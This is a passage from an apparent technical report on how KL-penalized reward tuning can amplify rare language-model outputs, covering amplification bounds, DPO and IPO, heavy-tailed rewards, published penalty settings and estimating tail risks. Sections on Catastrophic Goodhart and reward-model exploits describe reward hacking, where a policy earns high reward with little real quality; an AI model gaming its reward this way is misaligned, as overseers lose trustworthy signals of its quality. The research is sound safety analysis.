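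Whitening's failure is expected, since it leaves the range unbounded. Clipping's failure is harder to reconcile with the amplification bound. In the example above, only clipping entirely removes the exploit's advantage over a good answer. One possible explanation is that the mean and standard deviation were running values. The clipping window would then have risen with the model's scores, so training could move toward an exploit in stages even though the range was narrow at every moment.

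The sigmoid's success doesn't show that the bound took effect either. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and that the sigmoid helps because it is steepest near the scores where training starts and flattens out later. Consistent with this, they found a smaller benefit under GRPO, which has no critic. A reward range of 1 also allows a lot of amplification when β is small, such as 100 nats at β = 0.01, one of the coefficients they tried.

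They also changed Δ and β separately, which gives more direct evidence. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate, and lowering the reward ceiling had a similar effect. Both changes reduce how much amplification is possible. These experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

### When one answer always wins

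Bradley-Terry scores can have an infinite range even with only two possible answers. If a beats b every time, the best-fitting score gap, which equals the log-odds of a win, is infinite. Dividing it by the penalty β leaves it infinite, so the tilted optimum never produces b, however large β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, raise this problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that tunes a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the equation r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z cancels, leaving a loss for each comparison:

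loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−βm)))

Here m is the log-odds of the winning answer over the losing one under the tuned model, minus the same log-odds under the reference model. If the same answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as m grows for any β above zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes the argument as a claim that DPO overfits deterministic or nearly deterministic preferences and ignores the KL term.

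This can happen even when raters disagree. If people prefer a to b 80% of the time, there is about a 33% chance that five independent comparisons all favor a. A dataset that compares each pair only once makes every preference look certain. In that case, the gaps stay finite mainly because the network cannot fit every pair separately or because the developer stops training early, neither of which involves β.

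Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a more general objective that keeps the usual KL penalty. To compute the reward for a response y, they take the probability that y is preferred to a competing response, apply a non-decreasing function to it, and average the result over competing responses drawn from a fixed distribution. If the function is the log-odds, this recovers the unbounded Bradley-Terry score. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the method is identity preference optimization (IPO), and the reward is y's win rate. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and the amplification factor is at most exp(1/β).

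If two answers, a and b, are equally likely to be drawn as the opponent, a match between identical answers counts as half a win, and a always beats b, then their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. The gap of 0.5 moves the log-odds by 0.5/β, or 5 nats at β = 0.1. DPO would push the log-odds to infinity. The IPO training loss is smallest at 0.5/β because it penalizes the squared difference between m and 1/(2β). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues uses the same idea, with responses from the reference model as the opponents.

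The guarantee covers the optimum of the objective, which a model trained only on pairs may not reach. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that the IPO loss controls the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities without keeping either close to its value under the reference model. Both could fall far together, and the lost probability would go to texts that no rater compared.

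### All texts, or the ones that carry weight

The amplification bound uses the highest and lowest rewards over every text with positive reference probability, including gibberish that nobody will ever sample. A strict guarantee needs this full range, but the range is often far too wide for predicting what the tuned model will write, because a high reward matters only if the text's reference probability is large enough for the tuned model to produce it.

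Taking logs of the tilted optimum gives the condition:

log π*(y) = (r(y) − β log Z)/β − surprisal of y

Here β log Z is the break-even reward from the previous section. For a text to become common, its reward must exceed break-even by about β for every nat of surprisal. At β = 0.1, a text with a surprisal of 1,000 nats needs a reward about 100 points above break-even. Few learned scores are likely to reach that, and the reward of a string that Kwa and colleagues (introduced below) found by adversarial search fell far short. At β = 0.001, the same text needs a reward only about one point above break-even. So as the penalty weakens, more texts count toward the relevant reward range.

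Sampling thousands of outputs from the reference model and using their highest and lowest scores usually gives too small a reward range, because tuning can favor outputs much rarer than any in the sample.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m0 and standard deviation σ. This distribution has no upper limit, so Δ is infinite and the amplification bound gives no information. The tilted optimum still exists, and one can calculate it exactly. The tilt adds r/β to the exponent of the normal density, and completing the square gives

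−(r − m0)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − m0 − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant

The result is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of m0 + σ²/β. Since the variance stays at σ² throughout the tilt, the integral for the KL divergence in the previous section becomes σ² times the integral of λ from 0 to 1/β:

KL(π*, π0) = σ²/(2β²)

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the mean reward rises by 10 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 50 nats. The reference model would produce an output that good about once in 10^23 attempts. The best of a million samples is typically a little under 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion is about 6. The calculation therefore assumes that rewards follow a normal curve in a region where no one could have checked this by sampling, and where the reward model had no training examples.

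The answer depends heavily on this assumption. If the scores follow the normal curve up to 6 standard deviations and then stop, the tilted optimum at the same β has a mean of about 5.8 and a KL divergence of about 18 nats. You could hardly tell the two cases apart from a sample of a million outputs, but the predicted drift differs by a factor of nearly three.

The two formulas also give a simple relation between reward and drift:

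gain in mean reward = σ √(2 × KL)

This has the same form as an experimental finding that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained, that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. It would explain that finding if rewards were roughly normally distributed and training passed near the tilted optima for successively smaller values of β. It isn't evidence that either condition holds.

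The shift is σ/β standard deviations. A reward model with σ = 3 at β = 0.1 would move the mean reward by 30 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of 450 nats. Anyone who reports β for a learned reward should also report σ within a prompt, which is easy to estimate from samples even though Δ is not.

### Heavy tails

The Gaussian calculation works because very high rewards become rare faster than exp(r/β) grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which this is not true. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(ax) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive a. If the reference model's rewards have such a tail, Z is infinite at every β and there is no tilted optimum.

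Their first theorem says that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. To build it, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t. These outputs are worth at least t each, so they add about c or more to the mean. The cost in nats is at most about

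(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t))

For a tail that falls like e^-t, the logarithm equals t, and the KL divergence stays near c however large t is. For a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence increases with the threshold. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the probability that the reward X exceeds t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the mean reward by about 15 and adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 increases the mean by the same amount but adds only about 0.0003 nats, so a developer who watched only the KL divergence would see almost no drift.

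The second theorem covers light tails, where a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. The third extends the first to language models, and it applies because adding a token has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Kwa and colleagues then write the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed while quality itself is light-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. By the second theorem, the average quality of these policies cannot rise meaningfully above the reference model's. The paper's title names this outcome after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

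Their fourth theorem covers the hopeful case, in which quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The average quality of the tilted optimum then goes to infinity as β approaches zero. (For the optimum to exist at every β, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.) The result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a counterexample in which quality is normally distributed and the score contains large errors only where quality lies between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from that middle region, so selecting for them cannot raise average quality above 1. They also think independence fails in practice.

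The theorems about heavy tails prove that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, possibly along with quality. They say that a bounded or light-tailed reward is one way to prevent the problem.

### Testing the tails of two reward models

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier.

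The Llama text is the most relevant of the three because an ordinary chat model is a far more realistic reference than random tokens. But if rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 16,000 samples is only about 4 standard deviations above the mean, while the tilted optimum at σ = 1 and β = 0.1 would be centered 10 standard deviations above it. The tests are therefore evidence against an obviously heavy tail, but they don't reach the part of the distribution that tuning with a weak penalty would favor. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out rewards extreme enough to cause trouble, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

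They note in a footnote that no distribution over a finite set can be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A model with a limited context length can take only finitely many strings as input, so its scores have a maximum. Z is then finite, and the tilted optimum and Δ both exist. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the available strings.

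The softmax floor from the first section makes "large enough" more precise. It puts the log-probability of the least likely 100-token text at about −4,150 nats, so at β = 0.1, a reward 415 points above break-even would be enough to make even that text common. If the highest scores are well below that level, many improbable strings stay improbable whatever their rewards. If scores can run into the thousands, the finite maximum offers no practical protection.

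Capping the reward avoids all of this, but it can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the agent's reward is capped at some fixed profit or loss, it doesn't reflect the larger gains and losses that can occur. For Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. A cap does the least harm when very high scores are more likely to come from errors in the reward than from real differences in quality.

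### Penalties in published recipes

The table gives some published coefficients alongside the reward range. The last two rows come from Lambert's lecture on current training practice, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Open-instruct is a public training codebase, and TMax is a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal.

| Training setup | Reward range Δ | β | Δ/β in nats |
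|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, summarization with Pythia 1B | Learned score, no fixed limit | 0.03 to 0.08 | No known limit |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K with KL penalty | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, MATH (harder problems) | 3 | 0 | Infinite |
| Open-instruct, from Lambert | Depends on the task | 0.05 | 20 per point of reward |
| TMax, from Lambert | Depends on the task | 0 | Infinite |

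The positive coefficients are small. At β = 0.05, a reward range of 1 allows amplification by a factor of up to exp(20), or about 490 million. Ackermann and colleagues chose the summarization range for a hyperparameter search, and for another dataset they tried values up to 0.15. Even β = 0.15 allows up to 6.7 nats of amplification per point of reward.

Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. Lambert also shows a run of about a million episodes on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with β = 0. The reward climbs while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates, and he describes the run as healthy.

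With β = 0, the amplification bound is infinite and provides no evidence that tuning only reweighted common behaviors. The objective rates every distribution over the top-scoring texts equally, including one that always produces the least likely of them. In the limit as β approaches zero, by contrast, the optimal distribution keeps the reference model's proportions among those texts. The result of a run with β = 0 depends on the training algorithm, the number of steps and the outputs the model happens to sample. Lambert notes that training on the model's own samples tends to favor solutions with a low KL divergence even without a penalty, but this observed tendency doesn't provide a value to substitute for β.

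In other runs, β changes during training. According to Lambert, the first application of RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence and raised β when the measured divergence was above it or lowered β when it was below, by at most 2% per update. At that rate, β can halve in about 35 updates and fall tenfold in about 114. The starting value in such a run's configuration file is therefore a poor guide to the β that applied later, and the log of later values is a better source.

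### Resetting the reference model

Some training runs periodically replace the reference model with the current tuned model. The penalty then measures drift only from the latest reset, while β in the configuration stays the same. Suppose each round reaches its optimum before the reset. The first round multiplies π0(y) by exp(r(y)/β), the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after k rounds

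π_k(y) is proportional to π0(y) exp(k × r(y)/β)

Tuning for k rounds on the same reward, with each round's result as the next round's reference, gives the tilted optimum for a penalty of β/k on drift from the original reference model. Five rounds at β = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.06. With Δ = 1, the largest possible amplification factor rises from exp(3.3), or 28, to exp(16.7), or about 17 million. The KL divergence a developer monitors can stay small throughout, because each round's divergence from its own reference is at most Δ/β.

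Ackermann and colleagues derive this result and compare it with real runs on a summarization task. They trained against one reward model and used a second, larger one as the standard of true quality. With resets at β = 0.3, the training reward reached about the level the formula suggests, similar to a run at β = 0.06 without resets. But the second model's score was clearly higher with resets. Lowering β on the matching schedule while keeping the original reference didn't reproduce the improvement.

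The equivalence thus predicted the reward used in training but did not predict the difference in quality between the two runs. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this difference to the path training takes, because long rounds tend to settle in regions where small changes to the network hardly affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% but made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

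The same multiplication applies when successive training stages use different rewards. If a developer tunes a model with reward range Δ1 and penalty β1, then uses the result as the reference for a second stage with Δ2 and β2, the total amplification relative to the original model is at most exp(Δ1/β1 + Δ2/β2). Two stages that each allow 20 nats together allow 40, although the second stage's KL divergence from its reference cannot exceed 20. A claim about what tuning added to a pretrained model must therefore cover every stage since pretraining, and if any stage has β = 0, the bound is infinite.

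## Choose what counts as effective support

The amplification bound limits how many times more probable reward tuning can make an outcome. To use it to show what a tuned model will practically never say, one has to define the outcome and decide how small a probability counts as never. Research on reward tuning and text generation contains at least five definitions of effective support, which can give completely different results for the same model.

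| Definition | What belongs to the support | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence floor | Every text with π(y) > ε | Testing one given text |
| Smallest high-probability set | The fewest texts whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ | Separating ordinary outputs from unusual ones |
| Typical set | Every text of T tokens with −log π(y)/T within a small tolerance a of h, the entropy per token | Explaining how probability spreads over long texts |
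| Event threshold | Every event with π(E) > ε | Claims about behavior |
| Token cutoff | Every text whose tokens all survive a rule such as top-p | Describing what a sampler can write |

### A floor on the probability of a text

*SAGE* defines a model's empirical support as the set of correct completions with probability above ε, and sets ε to 10^-4 in an example. This definition is easy to apply to a given text, because one pass through the network gives the text's probability. It also keeps the support small, since at most 1/ε texts can have probability above ε.

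Its weakness is that an answer's probability falls with every token. The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is the average surprisal of the token it draws. Wu and colleagues measured this entropy and answer length for several models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Multiplying entropy by length gives a rough surprisal for an ordinary answer. In the table, ProRL-1.5B is an RLVR-tuned version of DeepSeek-1.5B, and DAPO-32B is an RLVR-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B.

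| Model | Entropy per token (nats) | Tokens per answer | Surprisal of an ordinary answer (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.42 | 5,700 | 2,400 | 85% |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.54 | 5,070 | 2,700 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.15 | 585 | 88 | 76% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.27 | 3,386 | 910 | 81% |

DeepSeek-1.5B is right 85% of the time, yet each of its answers has a probability of roughly e^-2400, or 1 in 10^1040. This figure is approximate, partly because Wu and colleagues sampled with settings that favor likely tokens, so the real answers probably had somewhat higher probabilities. Even with half the surprisal, they would be far below a probability floor of 10^-4. That floor corresponds to 9.2 nats, which a text at 0.42 nats per token reaches after 22 tokens.

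The floor also ranks models in the wrong order. Tuning made both models in the table more accurate but made their individual answers far less probable. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the drop is about 800 nats, mostly because its answers became almost six times as long. Judging support by the probability of single texts would suggest that the tuned model had lost nearly everything it could do.

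### Why long texts are all improbable

Claude Shannon explained this pattern in 1948 with a result now called the asymptotic equipartition property. In the simplest case, a source draws every token independently from the same distribution, so the surprisal of a text of T tokens is a sum of T independent terms, each with mean h. By the law of large numbers, the average surprisal per token approaches h as T grows. Nearly every long text the source produces therefore has a surprisal of about hT and a probability of about e^(-hT).

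Each such text has a probability between e^(-(h+a)T) and e^(-(h-a)T), where a is the tolerance. Their total probability cannot exceed 1, so there are at most e^((h+a)T) of them. That total is also close to 1, so there must be at least about e^((h-a)T). Almost all the probability therefore lies on about e^(hT) texts of roughly equal probability, called the typical set. "Roughly equal" applies to the exponents, so two texts in the set can still differ in probability by a factor of up to e^(2aT).

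For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats per toss, so 1,000 tosses have a typical surprisal of 325 nats, with a standard deviation of about 21. The most probable sequence, 1,000 heads, has a surprisal of 105 nats. It is e^220 times more probable than a typical sequence, but it will never come up in practice because there are so many more typical sequences. Even so, the typical sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, about e^325 out of e^693.

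McMillan and Breiman later extended the result to any source that is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics do not depend on the position in the text, and ergodic if the averages over one sufficiently long text match those over a large collection of texts.

Language models meet these conditions only roughly. Their answers have openings and endings, and vary in length. *SAGE* notes that entropy is high where several lines of reasoning are open and drops sharply during routine symbolic calculation. A bigger problem is that an early choice can determine the character of the rest of the answer. Suppose a model writes half its answers in a terse style at 0.2 nats per token and half in a discursive style at 0.6. The average is 0.4, but no answer is close to it, so a set built around 0.4 would be almost empty.

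For reasoning models, the approximation still gives a usable order of magnitude. On all five mathematics benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, DeepSeek-1.5B's entropy stays between 0.40 and 0.49 nats per token, while its average answer length ranges from 5,700 to 16,400 tokens. Its answers are longest on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, where an ordinary answer has a surprisal of about 7,400 nats. Differences in surprisal between benchmarks therefore come mainly from length, so no single minimum sequence probability could suit all five.

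### Two sets that adapt to length

The smallest high-probability set contains the most probable texts, added in order of probability until they hold at least 1 − δ of the total. It needs no fixed floor because its cutoff falls as texts get longer. Listing e^2400 texts is impossible, but the cutoff can be estimated by drawing 1,000 texts from the model and computing the log-probability of each. For δ = 0.01, the cutoff is the value that separates the lowest 1% from the rest. A text well below it is unusual for this model on this prompt.

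The typical set drops both unusually improbable texts and unusually probable ones. The sequence of 1,000 heads belongs to the smallest set but not to the typical set. For long texts from a source that meets Shannon's conditions, excluding these texts makes almost no difference to the total probability.

Neither set identifies which behaviors are reachable. When δ is 1%, the smallest set may leave out a behavior that occurs in 0.9% of outputs, if those outputs are long or oddly worded. The smallest set also isn't always unique. If 1,000 texts are equally likely and δ is 0.1, any 900 of them qualify. Both sets also contain behaviors that practically never occur. For example, about e^2369 texts, each with an ordinary surprisal of 2,394 nats, have a combined probability of only e^-25. Together they could make up a behavior that the reference model shows once in 70 billion outputs.

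Ordinary variation between texts makes such a behavior even harder to see. If the surprisals of 5,700 tokens were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 nat each, their total would have a standard deviation of about 75 nats across texts. A phrase that adds 25 nats to the total would not stand out from this variation, although tuning could make it common at Δ/β = 25.

### Cutoffs on single tokens

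Top-p, top-k and similar rules define support one token at a time. A text is in the support if the rule keeps each of its tokens at the step where it appears. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) take the N most probable next tokens as the support, because a few candidates hold nearly all the probability in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Tracking this support during training takes little compute. They found that RLVR shifts probability toward the top candidate and suppresses plausible alternatives.

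They connect this to exploration with a formula for the expected number of distinct next tokens in K independent attempts. The formula sums 1 − (1 − p)^K over all candidate tokens, where p is the candidate's probability. With two candidates at probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, eight attempts produce 1.98 distinct tokens on average. At 0.99 and 0.01, they produce 1.08, so nearly all attempts continue the same way. Different tokens don't always mean different behavior, though. *SAGE* observes that a surprising token often reflects only a rare number or an unusual phrasing.

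Token cutoffs fail as a definition of reachable behavior because small cuts compound over a long text. If top-p discards an average of 1% of the probability at each step, a 5,700-token text drawn from the full distribution contains no discarded tokens with probability 0.99^5700, about e^-57. Almost every text of that length that the full model writes would therefore fall outside its support. A single step can also exclude a fairly common behavior. If the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.96 and "No" with probability 0.02, top-p at 0.95 keeps only "Yes", and an answer the full model gives once in 50 attempts counts as impossible.

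Cutoffs can also include too much. If a behavior requires one particular series of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and every token passes the cutoff, the behavior counts as part of the support even though its probability is only 10^-40.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) gives a principled reason for choosing one cutoff over another in text generation. It applies the idea of typicality to single tokens. At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. It keeps the closest tokens until they hold a chosen share of the probability. The motivation is that people tend to spread information fairly evenly over what they say, and that the most probable texts are often dull or repetitive. The method does not rely on a theorem about long texts because it compares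 surprisal with entropy at each token.

Defining support by local typicality can exclude the model's most likely token. If one token has probability 0.3 and another 700 have 0.001 each, the entropy is 5.2 nats. The rare tokens each have a surprisal of 6.9 nats, which is closer to the entropy than the common token's 1.2, so a rule that keeps the closest tokens until they hold half the probability drops the common one. Dropping it may improve a story, but a definition of support should include the continuation the model produces most often.

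In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), Hewitt, Manning and Liang treat a language model as a mixture of two distributions. One is the true distribution of language, which gives many continuations zero probability, and the other is a smoothing distribution, which gives every continuation a little probability so that an unexpected word never causes infinite loss. Cutting off low-probability tokens then aims to remove the smoothing and recover the true support. They show that top-p often cuts too much. After "Donald", for example, it can leave only "Trump". They propose a probability cutoff that falls when many continuations are plausible.

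If they are right, most of what lies far down in a model's tail is an artifact of training and carries no information about language. That would be a good reason to discard it when generating text. But reward tuning tilts the model's probabilities according to the reward alone, so a string that belongs to no human language can become common if its reward is high enough.

### Thresholds on events

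Under the event threshold, the total probability of all the texts that count as the behavior must reach ε. DeepSeek-1.5B's correct answers pass easily, with a total of 85%, however long they are. The total also gives an expected frequency, so an event with probability 10^-4 should turn up about 100 times in a million outputs.

The drawback is that someone has to define the event, and the answer can depend on how broadly they define it. *SAGE*, for example, used keywords to find proofs by contradiction among correct solutions to AIME problems. On average, such proofs made up 0.7% of a problem's correct solutions before tuning, 0.8% after standard GRPO and 3.3% after GRPO with *SAGE*'s most successful variant. At ε = 0.01, proof by contradiction was outside the support before tuning and entered it only with the variant. Someone who defined the event as solving the problem by any method would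 have missed this change.

A definition can also be too broad. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in 1,000 attempts. With ε = 10^-4, "gives the correct final answer" is therefore in the effective support of a random number generator. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern that a checker that looks only at final answers may accept bad reasoning, and that with many samples even rare false acceptances can make a problem look solvable.

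Events that are individually negligible can also be common as a group. A thousand harmful behaviors with probability 10^-5 each, if they never occur together, have a combined probability of 1%. If the harm is what matters, the event should be "any of these behaviors", and it should be defined before anyone looks at the tuned model's outputs. Otherwise, someone can make almost any output look out of reach by describing it in enough detail.

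Of the five definitions, the event threshold fits claims about behavior best, because the amplification bound applies to events directly.

### A threshold that moves with the penalty

Let δ be the probability below which a behavior no longer matters after tuning. The usable replacement for the argument about literal support is:

If π0(E) ≤ δ × exp(−Δ/β), then π*(E) ≤ δ.

The proof uses the amplification bound, π*(E) ≤ exp(Δ/β) × π0(E). Since π0(E) is at most δ × exp(−Δ/β), the right-hand side is at most exp(Δ/β) × δ × exp(−Δ/β) = δ.

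Equivalently, every event that the tilted optimum produces with probability above δ had a reference probability above δ × exp(−Δ/β). Effective support after tuning, at threshold δ, is therefore contained in effective support before tuning at this lower threshold. The two thresholds are equal only when the penalty is infinitely strong. As β approaches zero, the lower threshold also approaches zero, and the bound excludes only events whose reference probability is exactly zero. This weakest case is the theorem about literal support from the first section.

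The required surprisal, in nats, is −log δ + Δ/β. The first term depends on how much the behavior matters and how often the model will run. Suppose a developer expects a billion requests and wants less than one expected occurrence, so δ is 10^-9 and the first term is 20.7 nats. At Δ/β = 10, the behavior's initial surprisal must be at least 30.7 nats, which means a probability of at most 4.5 × 10^-14. At Δ/β = 100, the requirement is 120.7 nats, or about 4 × 10^-53. Whether anyone can show that a behavior starts out this improbable is a separate measurement problem.

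The odds form gives a slightly better threshold. Writing F for exp(Δ/β) again, π*(E) is at most δ whenever

π0(E) ≤ δ / (δ + (1 − δ)F)

For small δ and large F, this is nearly equal to δ/F. At δ = 0.5 it is about twice δ/F, which can matter when the worry is that a behavior will dominate the model's output.

The condition is sufficient, not necessary, because an event's actual amplification can fall far short of the bound.

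In an earlier version of their paper, Wu and colleagues prove a bound for a single training update that has the same factor, exp(1/β). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the current model has KL divergence d from the reference model π0, and a text has probability at most τ under π0. Without added exploration, the text's probability after the update is at most exp(1/β) × (τ + √(2d)), in this report's convention. At the first update d is zero, and this reduces to the amplification bound. In later updates, the √(2d) term quickly makes the bound too loose to be useful. With d = 0.01 the term is already 0.14, so at β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't exclude any probability. The bound on the tilted optimum avoids this problem because it compares the final distribution with π0 directly.

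### Does a fixed threshold survive?

A much stronger claim would be that tuning cannot lift anything over a threshold that stays where it is. One example refutes it for the tilted optimum. Let correct answers to a problem have a reference probability of 10^-6, well below ε = 10^-4. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1, so Δ/β is 10 and the odds rise by a factor of 22,026:

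π*(E) = 0.022 / (1 + 0.022) ≈ 0.02

The event's probability ends up more than 200 times the threshold. It crosses ε once the odds factor exceeds 100, which happens at Δ/β = 4.6, or a β of about 0.22. *SAGE*'s experiments use a penalty coefficient of 0.05. Taken at face value with a 0/1 reward, that coefficient would raise the event's probability to 99.8% under the tilted optimum.

*SAGE* nevertheless reports a preservation theorem, which it credits to Wu and colleagues. The theorem assumes that ε is below the smallest probability that the training run's number of sampled answers (rollouts) could detect, and that sampling and updates follow standard procedures. Under these assumptions, every correct completion with a probability above ε after RLVR already had a probability above ε under the reference model. *SAGE* infers that conventional RLVR algorithms are "fundamentally incapable" of expanding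 empirical support.

The first difference between the theorem and the example is what they count. *SAGE*'s threshold applies to single completions. When answers run to thousands of tokens, practically no completion has a probability above 10^-4 before or after tuning, so both sets in the theorem are practically empty. A model that varied its wording could therefore go from never solving a problem to always solving it without violating the theorem.

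They also differ on learning. The tilted optimum takes account of every text, including those no training run will ever sample. *SAGE*'s runs drew eight rollouts per prompt, and even 10,000 would miss an event with probability 10^-6 about 99% of the time. The sampler also used min-p at 0.01, which discards any token less than 1% as likely as the top one. A real run could therefore easily fail to find the answers that reach 2% in the example. Training is unlikely to directly reinforce a text it never samples, but this does not keep the text's probability below ε. The network uses the same weights for all texts, so rewarding an answer to one problem also changes the probabilities of unsampled texts, sometimes upward.

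*SAGE*'s toy example shows a third difference. It has only two completions, a common one with probability 1 − 10^-6 and a rare one with probability 10^-6, and both are correct. Because they earn equal rewards, the rare one stays at 10^-6 whatever the penalty. If the common completion were wrong, this would be the example above, and the rare one would reach 2% at β = 0.1.

With a 0/1 reward, the earlier limit on top-scoring texts implies that a correct completion with reference probability q can rise to at most q/p, where p is the model's original success rate on the problem. If the penalty is weak enough, the completion crosses ε exactly when q/p exceeds ε. For q = 10^-6 and ε = 10^-4, p must be below 1%. *SAGE* is right that the tilt will not lift a rare alternative method above ε on problems the model already solves. On problems the model almost always fails, the tilt can lift a rare correct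 answer above ε, because the other correct answers have little probability too.

In the latest version of their paper, Wu and colleagues apply the threshold to whole problems and derive the opposite inclusion. Under the tilted optimum with a 0/1 reward, the total probability of correct answers to a problem never falls, so every problem above ε stays above it, and others can rise above it. Something else must therefore explain why the trained models they measured stopped solving some problems.

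*SAGE* proposes changing the anchor by multiplying the reference distribution by a guide function g(y), so the optimum becomes proportional to g(y) π0(y) exp(r(y)/β). In the toy example, the rare completion begins with a choice where entropy is 5 nats, and the guide gives it a factor of 121 and the common completion a factor of 1. This lifts the rare completion to 1.2 × 10^-4, just over the threshold. The toy example uses a guide strength of 30, while the main experiments use 0.3 and a slightly higher entropy cutoff. With those settings, one such choice would contribute a factor of only 2.1, and clearing the threshold would take seven.

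The guide also raises the amplification bound, because multiplying π0(y) by g(y) has the same effect as adding β log g(y) to the reward. The bound on log amplification rises from Δ/β to Δ/β + log(g_max/g_min). Because *SAGE* multiplies the guide's factors over all tokens, this extra term can grow with the length of the text. With the main experiments' settings, a token at which entropy is 2 nats contributes 0.215 nats. A text with 100 such tokens gains 21.5 nats over a text with none, slightly more than the 20 nats that a 0/1 reward allows at β = 0.05.

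## Estimate how probable a behavior was before tuning

Applying the threshold δ × exp(−Δ/β) requires the behavior's probability under the reference model. Counting how often the behavior appears in sampled outputs is enough if it is common, but the bound matters most for behaviors too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Before choosing a method, one has to fix the reference model, the prompt, the sampling settings and a test for whether an output shows the behavior, because changing any of these can change the log-probability by many nats.

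### Fix what the probability refers to

The reference model must be the one from which the KL penalty measures drift, which is often not a raw pretrained model. Wu and colleagues' "base" models include a DeepSeek model already trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning and an OLMo model that had already been through DPO. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs at a high rate, and that later training makes these outputs rare.

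Suppose a pretrained model insults the user in 1% of its replies, and safety training cuts this to one in ten million. A developer then tunes the safer model for reward with Δ/β = 12, which multiplies the odds of an insult by at most 163,000, so insults can reach at most 1.6% of replies. Applying the same factor to the pretrained model's 1% would wrongly suggest that insults could reach 99.9%. The pretrained model is the right reference only for bounding the total change since pretraining, which requires the summed bound for all stages.

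The prompt matters just as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 × 10^-12, compared with 1.5 × 10^-3 for the most effective rewording. The difference is 19.5 nats, about as much as a 0/1 reward allows at β = 0.05. The lower probability is far too small for them to check by counting, so the true gap may be smaller, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude for many requests. An estimate therefore applies only to one exact prompt, including any system prompt, and a claim about a whole training set needs estimates for many prompts.

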